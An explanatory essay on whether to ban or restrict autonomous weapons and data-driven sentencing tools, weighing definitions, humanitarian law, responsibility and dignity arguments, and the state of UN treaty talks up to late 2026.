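# Banning fully autonomous weapons and restricting AI in decisions such as sentencing

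## What counts as a fully autonomous weapon, and what bans and restrictions do

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Militaries already use simple versions, such as naval guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles. Some governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war) and a large coalition of campaign groups want a treaty to prohibit at least the more dangerous kinds. Lawmakers have mostly been less strict about other uses of AI in grave decisions. Before sentencing, for instance, some American judges see a computed estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the law generally allows them to use it under certain conditions.

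In both fields, regulators have to decide when to forbid a use of machines outright and when to permit it within limits. The answer depends a good deal on what people mean by words they use loosely, such as "autonomous" and "ban."

### One attack, step by step

NATO doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Definitions of autonomous weapons use a shorter list. Suppose an air force wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars. A sensor has to find something that is emitting a signal. A person or machine then has to identify the signal as coming from a hostile military radar rather than, say, a civilian airport. Selecting the radar means choosing it for attack over whatever else is in the area, and engaging it means directing force at it.

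A human can take part in this sequence in several ways, and the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) names the main ones. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human approves the target. For example, an officer picks out the radar on a screen, and the missile may then steer itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks the radar itself while an operator watches and can stop the attack. The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", also covers weapons that nobody supervises after activation.

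The Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, is an example of a weapon that operates without human supervision. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it flies to an area its operators have chosen, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human approval. Humans choose the kind of target, the area and the time of launch, but not the particular radar it attacks.

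Sari puts the Harpy between two extremes. One is a missile that flies to a target its operator has picked, so the missile selects nothing itself. The other is a weapon that would do everything a military headquarters does before a planned strike, including checking the intelligence and confirming that the target is lawful. Sari thinks no deployed weapon has the computing power or the access to intelligence to do that. So even with a highly autonomous weapon, people have usually done much of the selecting before they switch it on.

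The United States draws quite a precise line between approving a target and describing one. If an operator chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks, the operator has selected a target group, and a weapon confined to that formation is semi-autonomous. A weapon is autonomous if the operator chooses only a model of tank and the weapon then searches for tanks of that model.

Campaigners and companies tend to call a weapon "fully autonomous" when no human approves or supervises the individual attack, although usage varies. That sense excludes supervised weapons, which the directive's "autonomous weapon system" includes, and so excludes most of the autonomous weapons armies now field, apart from mines. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.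 The value of that supervision depends on the weapon, since an operator who has two seconds to stop a strike can supervise it only in a limited sense.

### Why the definitions differ

Most definitions of autonomous weapons, including those of the US directive and the ICRC, use the same two verbs, "select" and "engage". Tan (2026) therefore slightly overstates the disagreement in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* by saying that no one can agree on what the term means. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, it dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the meaning hardly changed because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new text defines an operator as a person. In September 2026, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), added "identifying" before the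 two verbs, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Definitions differ in how much each verb covers. In 2015 the ICRC took "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, while other participants in the UN talks have treated identification as a separate function. The distinction matters because a definition can require a weapon to perform every listed function by itself, or only some of them. Sari notes that fewer weapons qualify under the stricter version. If a weapon must identify, select and engage by itself to qualify, a manufacturer might stay outside the rules by leaving a human nominally in charge of identification.

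Experts also disagree about mines. The ICRC regards a mine that explodes when a person steps on it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because a sensor triggers the force and no human chooses the victim. Sari thinks a mine does not select a target, because it reacts to pressure without comparing candidates. The US directive excludes mines.

Interests also affect which definition people prefer. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep the definition broad so that both prohibitions and positive duties would cover more systems. A government that relies on automatic missile defences has a reason to want a narrow definition, at least if it fears that every weapon the definition covers will be banned. It has less reason to fear this under a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, because the definition then determines only which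 weapons the rules cover, not which ones are banned.

None of these definitions requires AI, though an autonomous weapon may use it. The American Phalanx naval gun has searched for, tracked and fired on incoming threats without operator input since 1980, and a pressure mine has no computer. Much military AI, meanwhile, is not a weapon. Project Maven, a US programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets. Both are decision-support systems, which give their output to a person who decides whether anyone fires.

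A ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore not cover most military AI, including tools that influence who is killed. Sari observes that some of these tools may reduce the operator's role to confirming a suggestion. People also tend to follow a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer who approves a long list of suggested targets in an afternoon meets the definition of human approval, but I doubt that would satisfy many advocates of human control.

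### Three rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, with or without a new treaty. Most of the debate is about three of its principles.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. A weapon that targets the acoustic signature of an enemy submarine is much less likely to hit civilians by mistake, because a submarine is a military objective "by nature", whereas a truck is one only while soldiers use it.

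Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying an enemy radar beside a block of flats is likely to harm more civilians than destroying an identical one in an empty field. Destroying either might bring a large military advantage during an air raid and very little the day after. A commander who picks a specific radar can weigh the harm against the advantage, but one who releases a weapon to find radars over the next several hours has to weigh them before anyone knows which radar it will attack, where or when.

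Under the duty of precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify targets, spare civilians, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues that this duty may oblige a commander to choose a slower weapon over an autonomous one that strikes too fast for anyone to stop, if the slower weapon would do the job and leave time to call off the strike.

The ICRC says a human must make these judgments when activating the weapon, and must make them for every strike that might follow, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. That is possible only if the area is small, the period short and the kind of target stable, so the ICRC wants limits on all three. Sari disagrees about verification, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the actual object the weapon is about to hit, so nobody can complete it before the weapon has found that object. If Sari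 is right, either somebody must stay involved after launch or the machine must carry out part of the check. The second option is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that only humans may make legal assessments. Existing law does not prohibit every autonomous weapon under either reading.

### What a ban does and what a restriction does

A ban forbids a thing or an act regardless of circumstances or safeguards, while a restriction permits it only under stated conditions, such as limits on place, purpose or target, or requirements for testing or human review. Actual rules mix the two, and it helps to look at four of their features separately.

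Weapons rules differ partly in what they regulate. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans their production, stockpiling, transfer and use. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons mostly leaves the weapons lawful but limits their use where civilians are concentrated. A rule can also cover a weapon's development or its use against a type of target.

A ban should have no exceptions, but drafters can put them into the definition. The Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits cluster munitions, but its definition excludes a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. An army can buy such a munition without breaking the ban, though a layperson would probably call it a cluster munition.

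Bans and restrictions also differ in who decides individual cases. Under a ban, the states that wrote the treaty have already decided, so a commander has no judgment to make. Restrictions leave a judgment to someone, who may be the commander estimating whether civilians will be near the target or a senior official approving a weapon before the army fields it.

Finally, breaches have to be detectable. Bans on objects are usually easier to enforce in this respect than conditions on use, because a prohibited mine in a warehouse is itself the evidence. To prove that a commander broke a condition on use, an investigator needs to know where and when the attack took place and what the commander could have known. Bans on objects have less of an advantage when the objects are autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense has rules for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and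 an inspector who looks at one in a depot will not learn which mode its crew uses in battle. For this reason alone, I expect a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would be harder to police than a ban on mines, unless it also gave inspectors access to software or records of use.

A ban on a narrow class of weapons can also be a restriction on a wider class. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines but allows anti-vehicle mines, so it restricts mines in general by type of target. Similarly, before the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) requested a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule confining the others to military objectives by nature. This proposal can accurately be called either a ban on killer robots or a set of limits on autonomous weapons. Some of the disagreement between supporters of bans and supporters of restrictions is therefore about which class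 of weapon to name. But that doesn't account for all of it, because under the ICRC's proposal no amount of testing or senior approval would make an anti-personnel autonomous weapon lawful.

### Sentencing, and what makes a tool open-ended

In criminal sentencing, a judge usually aims to punish the offence in proportion to its gravity, deter this offender and others, help the offender reform, and protect the public. These aims can conflict. For example, a young man who has committed a minor theft may be quite likely to steal again. That argues for a longer sentence if the aim is to protect the public, but it doesn't make the theft more serious.

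Prediction matters most for protecting the public. *A Framework for the Efficient and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Hunter, Bagaric and Stobbs, 2020) treats community safety as the consideration that bail, sentencing and parole have in common. Judges have long estimated the danger a defendant poses from experience and intuition, while a risk assessment tool uses the defendant's traits and the record of earlier offenders. Suppose a tool gives a defendant 7 out of 10, and police rearrested 45 of every 100 earlier defendants with that score within two years. The score places the defendant in that group, but it does not show whether this defendant belongs with the 45 who were rearrested or the 55 who were not. Rearrest is also not the same as reoffending, since it depends partly on where the police look.

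Most sentencing tools advise the judge, who reads the score along with everything else and can depart from it, as with COMPAS, the commercial tool in a well-known Wisconsin case. A tool could instead set the sentence itself, and Hunter and colleagues record that some scholars have already called for automatic sentencing. Lawyers call a decision with legal or similarly serious effect "solely automated" when no human meaningfully makes or reviews it. "Meaningfully" is hard to define, because a judge who signs whatever sentence the software proposes is still formally the one deciding, much like the officer with the long list of targets.

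Advisory tools also differ in how much the law settles about them in advance. A statute might list the facts a tool may use, such as age and previous convictions, define the outcome to predict as a new conviction for a violent offence within three years, and let judges use the result only to choose a community sentence over prison. Anyone could then check whether a judge had stayed within those terms. By contrast, a company's model might draw on whatever the case files contain and report a level of "risk" without defining the outcome. The judge could use it to lengthen or shorten a sentence, or without any particular purpose.

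The second tool is an open-ended data-driven sentencing tool. It derives a score or a sentence from case data, and the law leaves at least one of three things unsettled: its inputs, the outcome it predicts, or how a judge may use it. This is a working definition, not an established legal term. Open-endedness is a matter of degree, so a tool with fixed inputs and a vague purpose is a milder case than one with nothing fixed. An open-ended tool does not have to use machine learning. Even a simple points table qualifies if the law does not specify what the points are for.

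## The campaign for a complete ban and its critics, from 2012

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that urged governments to adopt a treaty against developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons before armies fielded them. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued mainly that machines lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that the law deters fewer unlawful killings if it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them.

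The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that took up the demand for a ban, began in April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, submitted a report on the weapons to the UN Human Rights Council. He asked for less than the campaign did, namely national moratoria on testing, producing, transferring and using the weapons until states agreed on a framework. That November, 117 parties to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject.

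Human Rights Watch stated the principle behind the ban in a 2013 letter to the American ambassador Eileen Donahoe: a human being must always make the decision to use lethal force against a human being. The proposed ban went further than this principle. It would also have covered weapons that hunt radars or submarines, which direct force at objects even if people die as a result. *Losing Humanity* also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person supervised it in name only.

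Critics have answered all of the campaign's main arguments, and some of their answers change which policy an argument supports. Governments have a reason to wait if the problem is that machines are not yet accurate enough, and a reason to ban the weapons permanently if machines must never choose whom to kill.

### Whether machines can apply the laws of war

*Losing Humanity* imagines a mother running towards her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier might recognise a frightened parent and a game, while an autonomous weapon might detect one person charging and two people with guns. Heyns adds other hard cases, such as a fighter too badly wounded to fight, soldiers who are surrendering, and a civilian carrying a large piece of metal. In wars against insurgents, the attacker often has to identify fighters by what they do, so a machine would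 have to infer intentions from conduct.

Proportionality looks even harder to program. Lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense", "good faith" and the standard of a reasonable military commander, and it isn't obvious how to express those in code.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that the right comparison is with real soldiers, who get frightened and angry. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once to survive. A robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and hold its fire until the stranger shoots. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack against constraints taken from the laws of war and blocks any that would breach them. Extending this reasoning, Heyns notes that if robots complied with the law better than soldiers, armies might have a duty to use them, much as some human rights groups have said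 armies should use guided bombs where they have them.

Arkin's reply makes the objection depend on comparing two error rates, but it doesn't show that robots would do better. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) use *r*₁ for a civilian's risk of unjust death from an all-human force and *r*₂ for the risk from a force that includes robots. Arkin expects *r*₂ to be lower than *r*₁, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. Simpson and Müller call the question deep and difficult.

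Whether robots could meet the standard probably depends on the setting. Simpson and Müller think they could in air-to-air combat, underwater, in space and in nearly uninhabited country, where civilians are rare or easy to recognise. They also suggest that robots could patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and attack tanks and artillery, which have distinctive heat and shape signatures. Their other example, the pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns that Islamic State used in Syria, is weaker. At least once fighters learn to cover the gun, robots would face the ICRC's problem of telling them from civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape. Simpson and Müller admit that fighters would adapt and that some would use human shields, so the software would have to calculate proportionality. They treat this as manageable, but Heyns was unsure that a computer could make that calculation.

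The legal objection therefore supports keeping autonomous weapons away from towns and from targets that resemble civilian objects, and making armies prove a weapon's accuracy before they use it. It gives no reason to forbid a weapon that has passed a demanding test, and sensors and software have improved a great deal since 2012. Heyns thought machines might comply with the law in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield where a weapon only returned fire, and he put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy them. Arkin, too, has preferred a moratorium to a ban.

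### The responsibility gap

For its argument about accountability, *Losing Humanity* drew on the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, but here it is unclear whom they should charge. The argument runs as follows:

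1. It is ethical to use a weapon only if someone can normally bear moral and legal responsibility for the people it kills.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon cannot fairly bear that responsibility.
3. The commander who sends the weapon into battle cannot fairly bear it.
4. The machine cannot bear it.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

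Sparrow says "normally" because he accepts that some deaths in war are nobody's fault. He objects to weapons that make such deaths typical. In his view, an army that cannot say who is responsible for killing its enemies treats them like vermin, and their relatives are owed an account of who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify a culprit.

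Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. And a system that learns from experience will make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, because armies already blame officers when a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own target, the commander's orders influence the choice without determining it, so a court would be punishing the commander for an act he or she did not control.

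Sparrow thinks that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires real suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would hardly satisfy a victim's family. A machine that could really suffer would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of soldiers would then defeat the purpose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* presents Sparrow's argument as the objection that there is no appropriate subject of punishment. Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to answer for what they do.

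This argument only partly fits the campaign's ban. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his conclusion covers only machines far more sophisticated than a Harpy. The argument also extends to cases in which a human gives the final approval, which the ban would not cover. For example, a fighter pilot may fire because an AI system has marked an icon on the display as hostile, and Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon was wrong.

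Simpson and Müller criticize the comparison with children. They argue that when the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, its leader Joseph Kony and his lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is likewise responsible, even if the learner can almost drive. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is nearly competent is negligence, so armies that deploy nearly autonomous robots would be responsible for what the robots do.

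Simpson and Müller then explain how blame works for engineered things. An engineer builds a bridge to carry five-ton vehicles and to withstand an agreed range of temperatures and earthquakes. If a seven-ton truck brings it down, the driver is responsible. If the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to build for such a flood could do more good elsewhere. They call the required reliability a "tolerance level". For weapons, regulators would set it, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the stated conditions of use. Each group would be to blame for deaths caused by its own failure.

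Some people would still die from errors that the required reliability allows for. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for these deaths, even if, say, one civilian were attacked for every 100 combatants. They argue that this remaining gap in responsibility is tolerable, provided the civilians could reasonably accept the risk. They test this argument on a population of 20 million, using two policies from the philosopher James Lenman (E and F) and one of their own (G).

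| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but increases a million people's risk fivefold. G raises nobody's risk, though some people benefit more than others. Simpson and Müller think robots would work like G if *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁, because the soldiers who stay at home would escape the danger altogether and civilians on the other side would be somewhat safer than if humans did the fighting. The army must also make *r*₂ as low as is technologically feasible.

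The argument's weak point is its comparison with *r*₁, which assumes that the army would otherwise fight the same war with human soldiers. Heyns observes that when the public won't support a ground invasion, the true alternative to unmanned weapons may be to use no force at all. In that case robots raise the risk to civilians, which puts civilians in the position that makes F objectionable. Total deaths could also rise if wars became more frequent, even if each war killed fewer people. Simpson and Müller concede that this objection is serious and don't try to answer it. A practical difficulty is that the army that wants the weapon would probably also estimate *r*₂, while the people who bear the risk live in the country it is attacking.

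Schulzke, another critic, argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military hierarchy can solve the problem of assigning responsibility because it already distributes responsibility among many people. But the existing law of command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons well. Heyns explains that it applies only when a commander knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime and failed to prevent it, or did not punish it afterwards. Officers may not understand a weapon's software well enough to have known what it would do. This limit matters less with human subordinates, because a court can still try them.

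Legislators could change the rule, and Heyns lists several possibilities: assigning responsibility before the weapon is used, recording every lethal use and reviewing the footage, splitting liability among the people involved, and amending the law of command responsibility. He is more doubtful about leaving victims to sue the manufacturer, since they would have to sue from abroad and would often lack the money.

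Critics of *Losing Humanity* have also questioned whether the responsibility gap exists. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that if a machine is a genuine agent, it is responsible for what it decides, and if it is not, its "decisions" are those of the people behind it, who are responsible. For the weapons armies have today, it seems right to hold the people responsible. The responsibility argument then supports conditions on the weapons' use, such as a named officer for each deployment and compulsory recording. A ban would still make sense for a weapon so unpredictable that no officer could fairly accept responsibility for it.

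### Dignity and acting for the right reasons

Heyns thinks it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do and an officer answered for every strike. The objection would apply even when the target is an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully shoot. On this view, a human being has to make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death. He writes that machines lack "morality and mortality". When he presented his findings in Geneva, he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). He also worries about the loss of mercy, because soldiers sometimes behave better than the law requires and a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do so.

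The philosopher Peter Asaro turns the idea into a legal argument. He argues that IHL implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force, so any killing by an automated process is arbitrary. In support, Heyns cites the Hague Convention's requirement that combatants have a person in command and the Martens Clause, an old provision that applies "the principle of humanity" in armed conflict. Neither text settles the matter. A unit equipped with robots still has a commander, so the Hague text supports Asaro only if it means that a person must command each killing. Heyns also remarks that societies don't use machines for judgments such as deciding court cases, but risk scores in sentencing complicate that comparison.

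Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that no set of rules can capture moral reasoning, so a programmer cannot give a machine good moral judgment. They also argue that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. To support this second claim, they imagine a sociopath who joins an army and kills only lawful targets but is indifferent to the moral reasons for and against killing them. Many people would not want him in the army, however well he followed the rules.

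Their 2015 claim about rules is less secure now. Engineers train many systems on examples instead of writing rules for them, and such a system might match human judgments that nobody can codify, though it might also be harder to predict. Such progress does not affect their claim about reasons, which concerns the machine's motives, or lack of them, and not its behaviour.

The standard reply is that missiles and mines don't deliberate either. Simpson and Müller use the example of artillery, which kills large numbers of people indirectly, but which only someone with a romantic view of medieval chivalry would now call disrespectful. They expect people to get used to robots in the same way, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. They also cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's observation that convention makes a punch in the mouth an insult as well as an injury. If convention determines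 what counts as disrespect, a new convention could make killing by robot no more disrespectful than killing by artillery.

The prediction may be correct, but that would not settle the moral question, because people can get used to things that are wrong. Mines are also a poor example for the critics, because according to Heyns they were banned partly for the absence of human deliberation.

Artillery is a harder case for the campaign. Its supporters can say that somebody deliberated, because an officer chose where and when to fire. But somebody also chooses the area, time and type of target for a Harpy. If deliberating about a type of target is enough, some autonomous weapons satisfy the dignity argument. If the officer has to consider each person who will die, shelling a trench also fails the test, and the campaign has never proposed banning that.

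A narrower version of the argument avoids this problem. Perhaps it is degrading for a machine to sort people into those it will kill and those it will spare, using sensor data about them. A shell doesn't sort anyone, and a weapon that searches for radars sorts objects. On this version, only weapons that target people are wrong in themselves, and one of the ICRC's two proposed prohibitions covers the same weapons. Sparrow's own view has become more qualified. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) first sets out an ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific circumstances, then looks for a case against it in the idea of respect.

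Heyns calls dignity an overriding consideration, so no level of technical competence could justify the weapons if killing by machine is wrong in principle. Purves and his co-authors make the weaker claim that using autonomous weapons is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it which stronger reasons could outweigh. The difference matters if machines turn out to be safer. If robots guarding a town would kill five civilians by mistake and soldiers would kill ten, anyone who agrees with Heyns has to accept five more deaths so that no machine makes the choice. Supporters of a permanent ban on dignity grounds must either accept such a result or be confident that the case will never arise.

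### Cheap mass killing and proliferation

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reports over 4,900 signatures from researchers in those fields and 27,800 from other people. The letter is mainly about what would happen after the first armies adopted autonomous weapons, and the signatories expected an arms race. They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so factories could produce them cheaply and in bulk, and they would reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would not cover defensive systems.

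Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, argues that the number of trained pilots limits how many attacks can be made with remotely piloted drones. Without that limit, a small group could release thousands of small autonomous armed drones, each searching for people who match a description. These could kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction while leaving buildings intact and sparing everyone outside the chosen group.

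Sparrow argued in 2007 that once one country could field weapons that needed no human oversight, every other country would have a powerful incentive to follow, because human approval slows a weapon down and communication links are easy to attack. Heyns warned that the first users would not keep their advantage and that criminals might capture or hack the machines. He also warned that governments could use them against their own people, because robots don't question their commanders or stage coups.

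Better targeting does not answer this argument. If the worry is a massacre of a particular ethnic group, a weapon that distinguishes between people more accurately is more dangerous. The argument does depend on whether a ban would work, and the best-known reply addresses that question.

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would fail. They expect armies to automate weapons gradually, first the steering and then the identification of targets, with no clear point at which a weapon crosses from permitted automation into prohibited autonomy. They also expect the states that most want the technology to stay out of the treaty or cheat, which would put the states that comply at a disadvantage. A ban might also lead to more civilian deaths if machines turn out to be more precise than humans. Anderson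 and Waxman prefer to adapt existing law gradually, through national reviews of new weapons and shared standards that leading military powers develop as the technology matures.

Simpson and Müller also oppose a ban, but they don't accept the argument that an arms race is inevitable. They cite the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines as evidence that many states will give up a useful weapon. They add that it is easier for states to forgo a weapon they have never had than to give up one they already rely on, which is a reason to settle the matter early.

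The alternative that Anderson and Waxman prefer relies on the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties. But Heyns points out that these reviews are internal and depend on good faith, and that states don't have to disclose the results. A rival government would therefore learn little from them about whether it could safely hold back. The reviews also assess only whether a weapon is lawful, and a cheap drone that is lawful when a disciplined army uses it could still be a disaster once a militia obtains it.

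A ban could limit terrorists' access to fully autonomous weapons, even though terrorists don't sign treaties and hobbyists can buy many of the parts. If it kept large manufacturers out of the business, a group would have to build its own weapons and would probably have fewer than if it could buy them or steal them from military stocks. This would hold only if the main producing countries joined and kept their word, and it is unclear whether inspectors could verify that. Heyns acknowledged that these weapons may be harder to restrict than others because they combine several technologies, many of which have other uses.

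Erich Riesen goes beyond the claim that a ban would fail, arguing in a 2022 article that states fighting a just war have a moral reason to use autonomous weapons, provided the weapons reliably follow the laws of war. A drone already protects its pilot from being killed, and an autonomous weapon would also spare the pilot the psychological and moral harm of killing. Riesen adds that armies with robots could risk using non-lethal force, because nobody on their side would die if it failed to stop the enemy. Adewumi and colleagues object that he does not say whose laws of war he means or how anyone would validate the weapons' reliability.

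The complaint about validation is the stronger of the two, because the basic rules of IHL are widely shared, and a state can easily promise that its weapon follows them, but the promise is hard to check. Riesen also disagrees with Heyns about whether soldiers should feel the emotional burden of killing. Heyns wants somebody to feel it for each death, partly because people who have felt it are slower to start wars, while Riesen considers it an injury that a government should spare its soldiers if it can.

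### Arguments that better technology could answer

An objection is contingent if improving the weapons could remove it, and in-principle if it would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Only the objection in the first row of the table is clearly contingent in this sense, though several others depend on laws or politics that could change.

| Objection | Effect of more accurate weapons | What else could answer it | The rule it best supports |
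|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot apply distinction and proportionality | Answers it, one setting at a time | Limits on place and type of target | Conditions, or a moratorium until the weapons pass tests |
| Nobody is responsible | None | Laws that assign responsibility in advance | Conditions, with a ban on weapons too unpredictable to answer for |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | None | Nothing, if the premise is true | A permanent ban on weapons that target people |
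| Weapons will spread and allow mass killing | May make it worse | Effective controls on production and sale | A ban on cheap anti-personnel weapons for as long as the danger lasts |
| Governments will go to war more readily | May make it worse | Political checks on the use of force | Limits on use, though a ban would also help |

A moratorium suits the legal objection best, because tests could eventually show whether the weapons comply with the law. It needs a stated condition for ending, or it becomes a ban by default. Heyns proposed one that would end with an international agreement rather than a technical result, so a few states could have prolonged it by refusing to agree. For those who accept the dignity argument, a moratorium is at best a stopgap, since no later evidence could make the weapons acceptable. People who hold either objection can still vote for the same measure, and will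 discover how much they disagree only if the weapons become able to comply with the law.

The table does not support a permanent ban on every autonomous weapon. Only the arguments about dignity and mass killing call for prohibition and would still hold if the weapons were accurate, and both concern weapons that target people. They give little reason to ban a torpedo that attacks only submarines. Simpson and Müller summarise their position as "Regulate; don't ban", which is better supported than a ban for weapons that attack military objects in empty places. It is not better supported for cheap weapons that select human targets, mainly because a tolerance level governs how well a weapon works but does not control who acquires it.

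### What the campaign asks for now

The campaign has moved towards much the same division. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from August, calls for a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, with rules on meaningful human control and a prohibition on systems that target people. This two-tier approach would allow some of the weapons that the coalition wanted to outlaw in 2013. The coalition's website still uses the older language in places, including an invitation to sign a petition for a treaty "banning killer robots".

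The weapons have changed as well. Human Rights Watch (2014) wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, though this was true only on a demanding definition, since the Harpy already chose which radars to attack. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots had reported autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine. In November an Amnesty International programme director said that they were "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026). A ban can no longer be wholly pre-emptive, because some governments would have to give up weapons they are using in a war. The campaign has therefore lost some of the advantage that Simpson and Müller saw in acting early.

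Many states support some kind of treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have at some point backed a legally binding instrument, and more than 70 that would start from the GGE's draft text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the final version, adopted in September, a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it said the report did not reflect all the progress states had made. Before the CCW's Review Conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that civilians would be left "dangerously exposed" if states failed to act there. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporting states at 98.

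These figures measure support for a binding instrument, not support for the ban proposed in 2012 or even the narrower prohibition the campaign now wants. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that states in the GGE had not addressed anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It still urged them to open negotiations on the existing text and add the prohibition during the talks.

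## The United Nations draft, which prohibits some weapons and restricts others

The text that Stop Killer Robots wants states to negotiate on derives from a proposal the ICRC published in May 2021. The ICRC proposed two bans, and limits on all other autonomous weapons. Many governments have since taken up this two-tier approach, and the GGE spent three years trying to find wording for it that everyone could accept. The report the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 keeps the outline of the ICRC's proposal but contains neither ban.

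### The Red Cross proposal

One ban would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander who doesn't know roughly what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether it will spare civilians, and international humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A weapon that keeps learning after launch, and so changes what it treats as a target, is probably the clearest candidate. The word "sufficiently" matters because no weapon is fully predictable. Artillery shells miss too, but gunners know roughly how often and by how far. The ban would apply to weapons for which nobody can give such an estimate.

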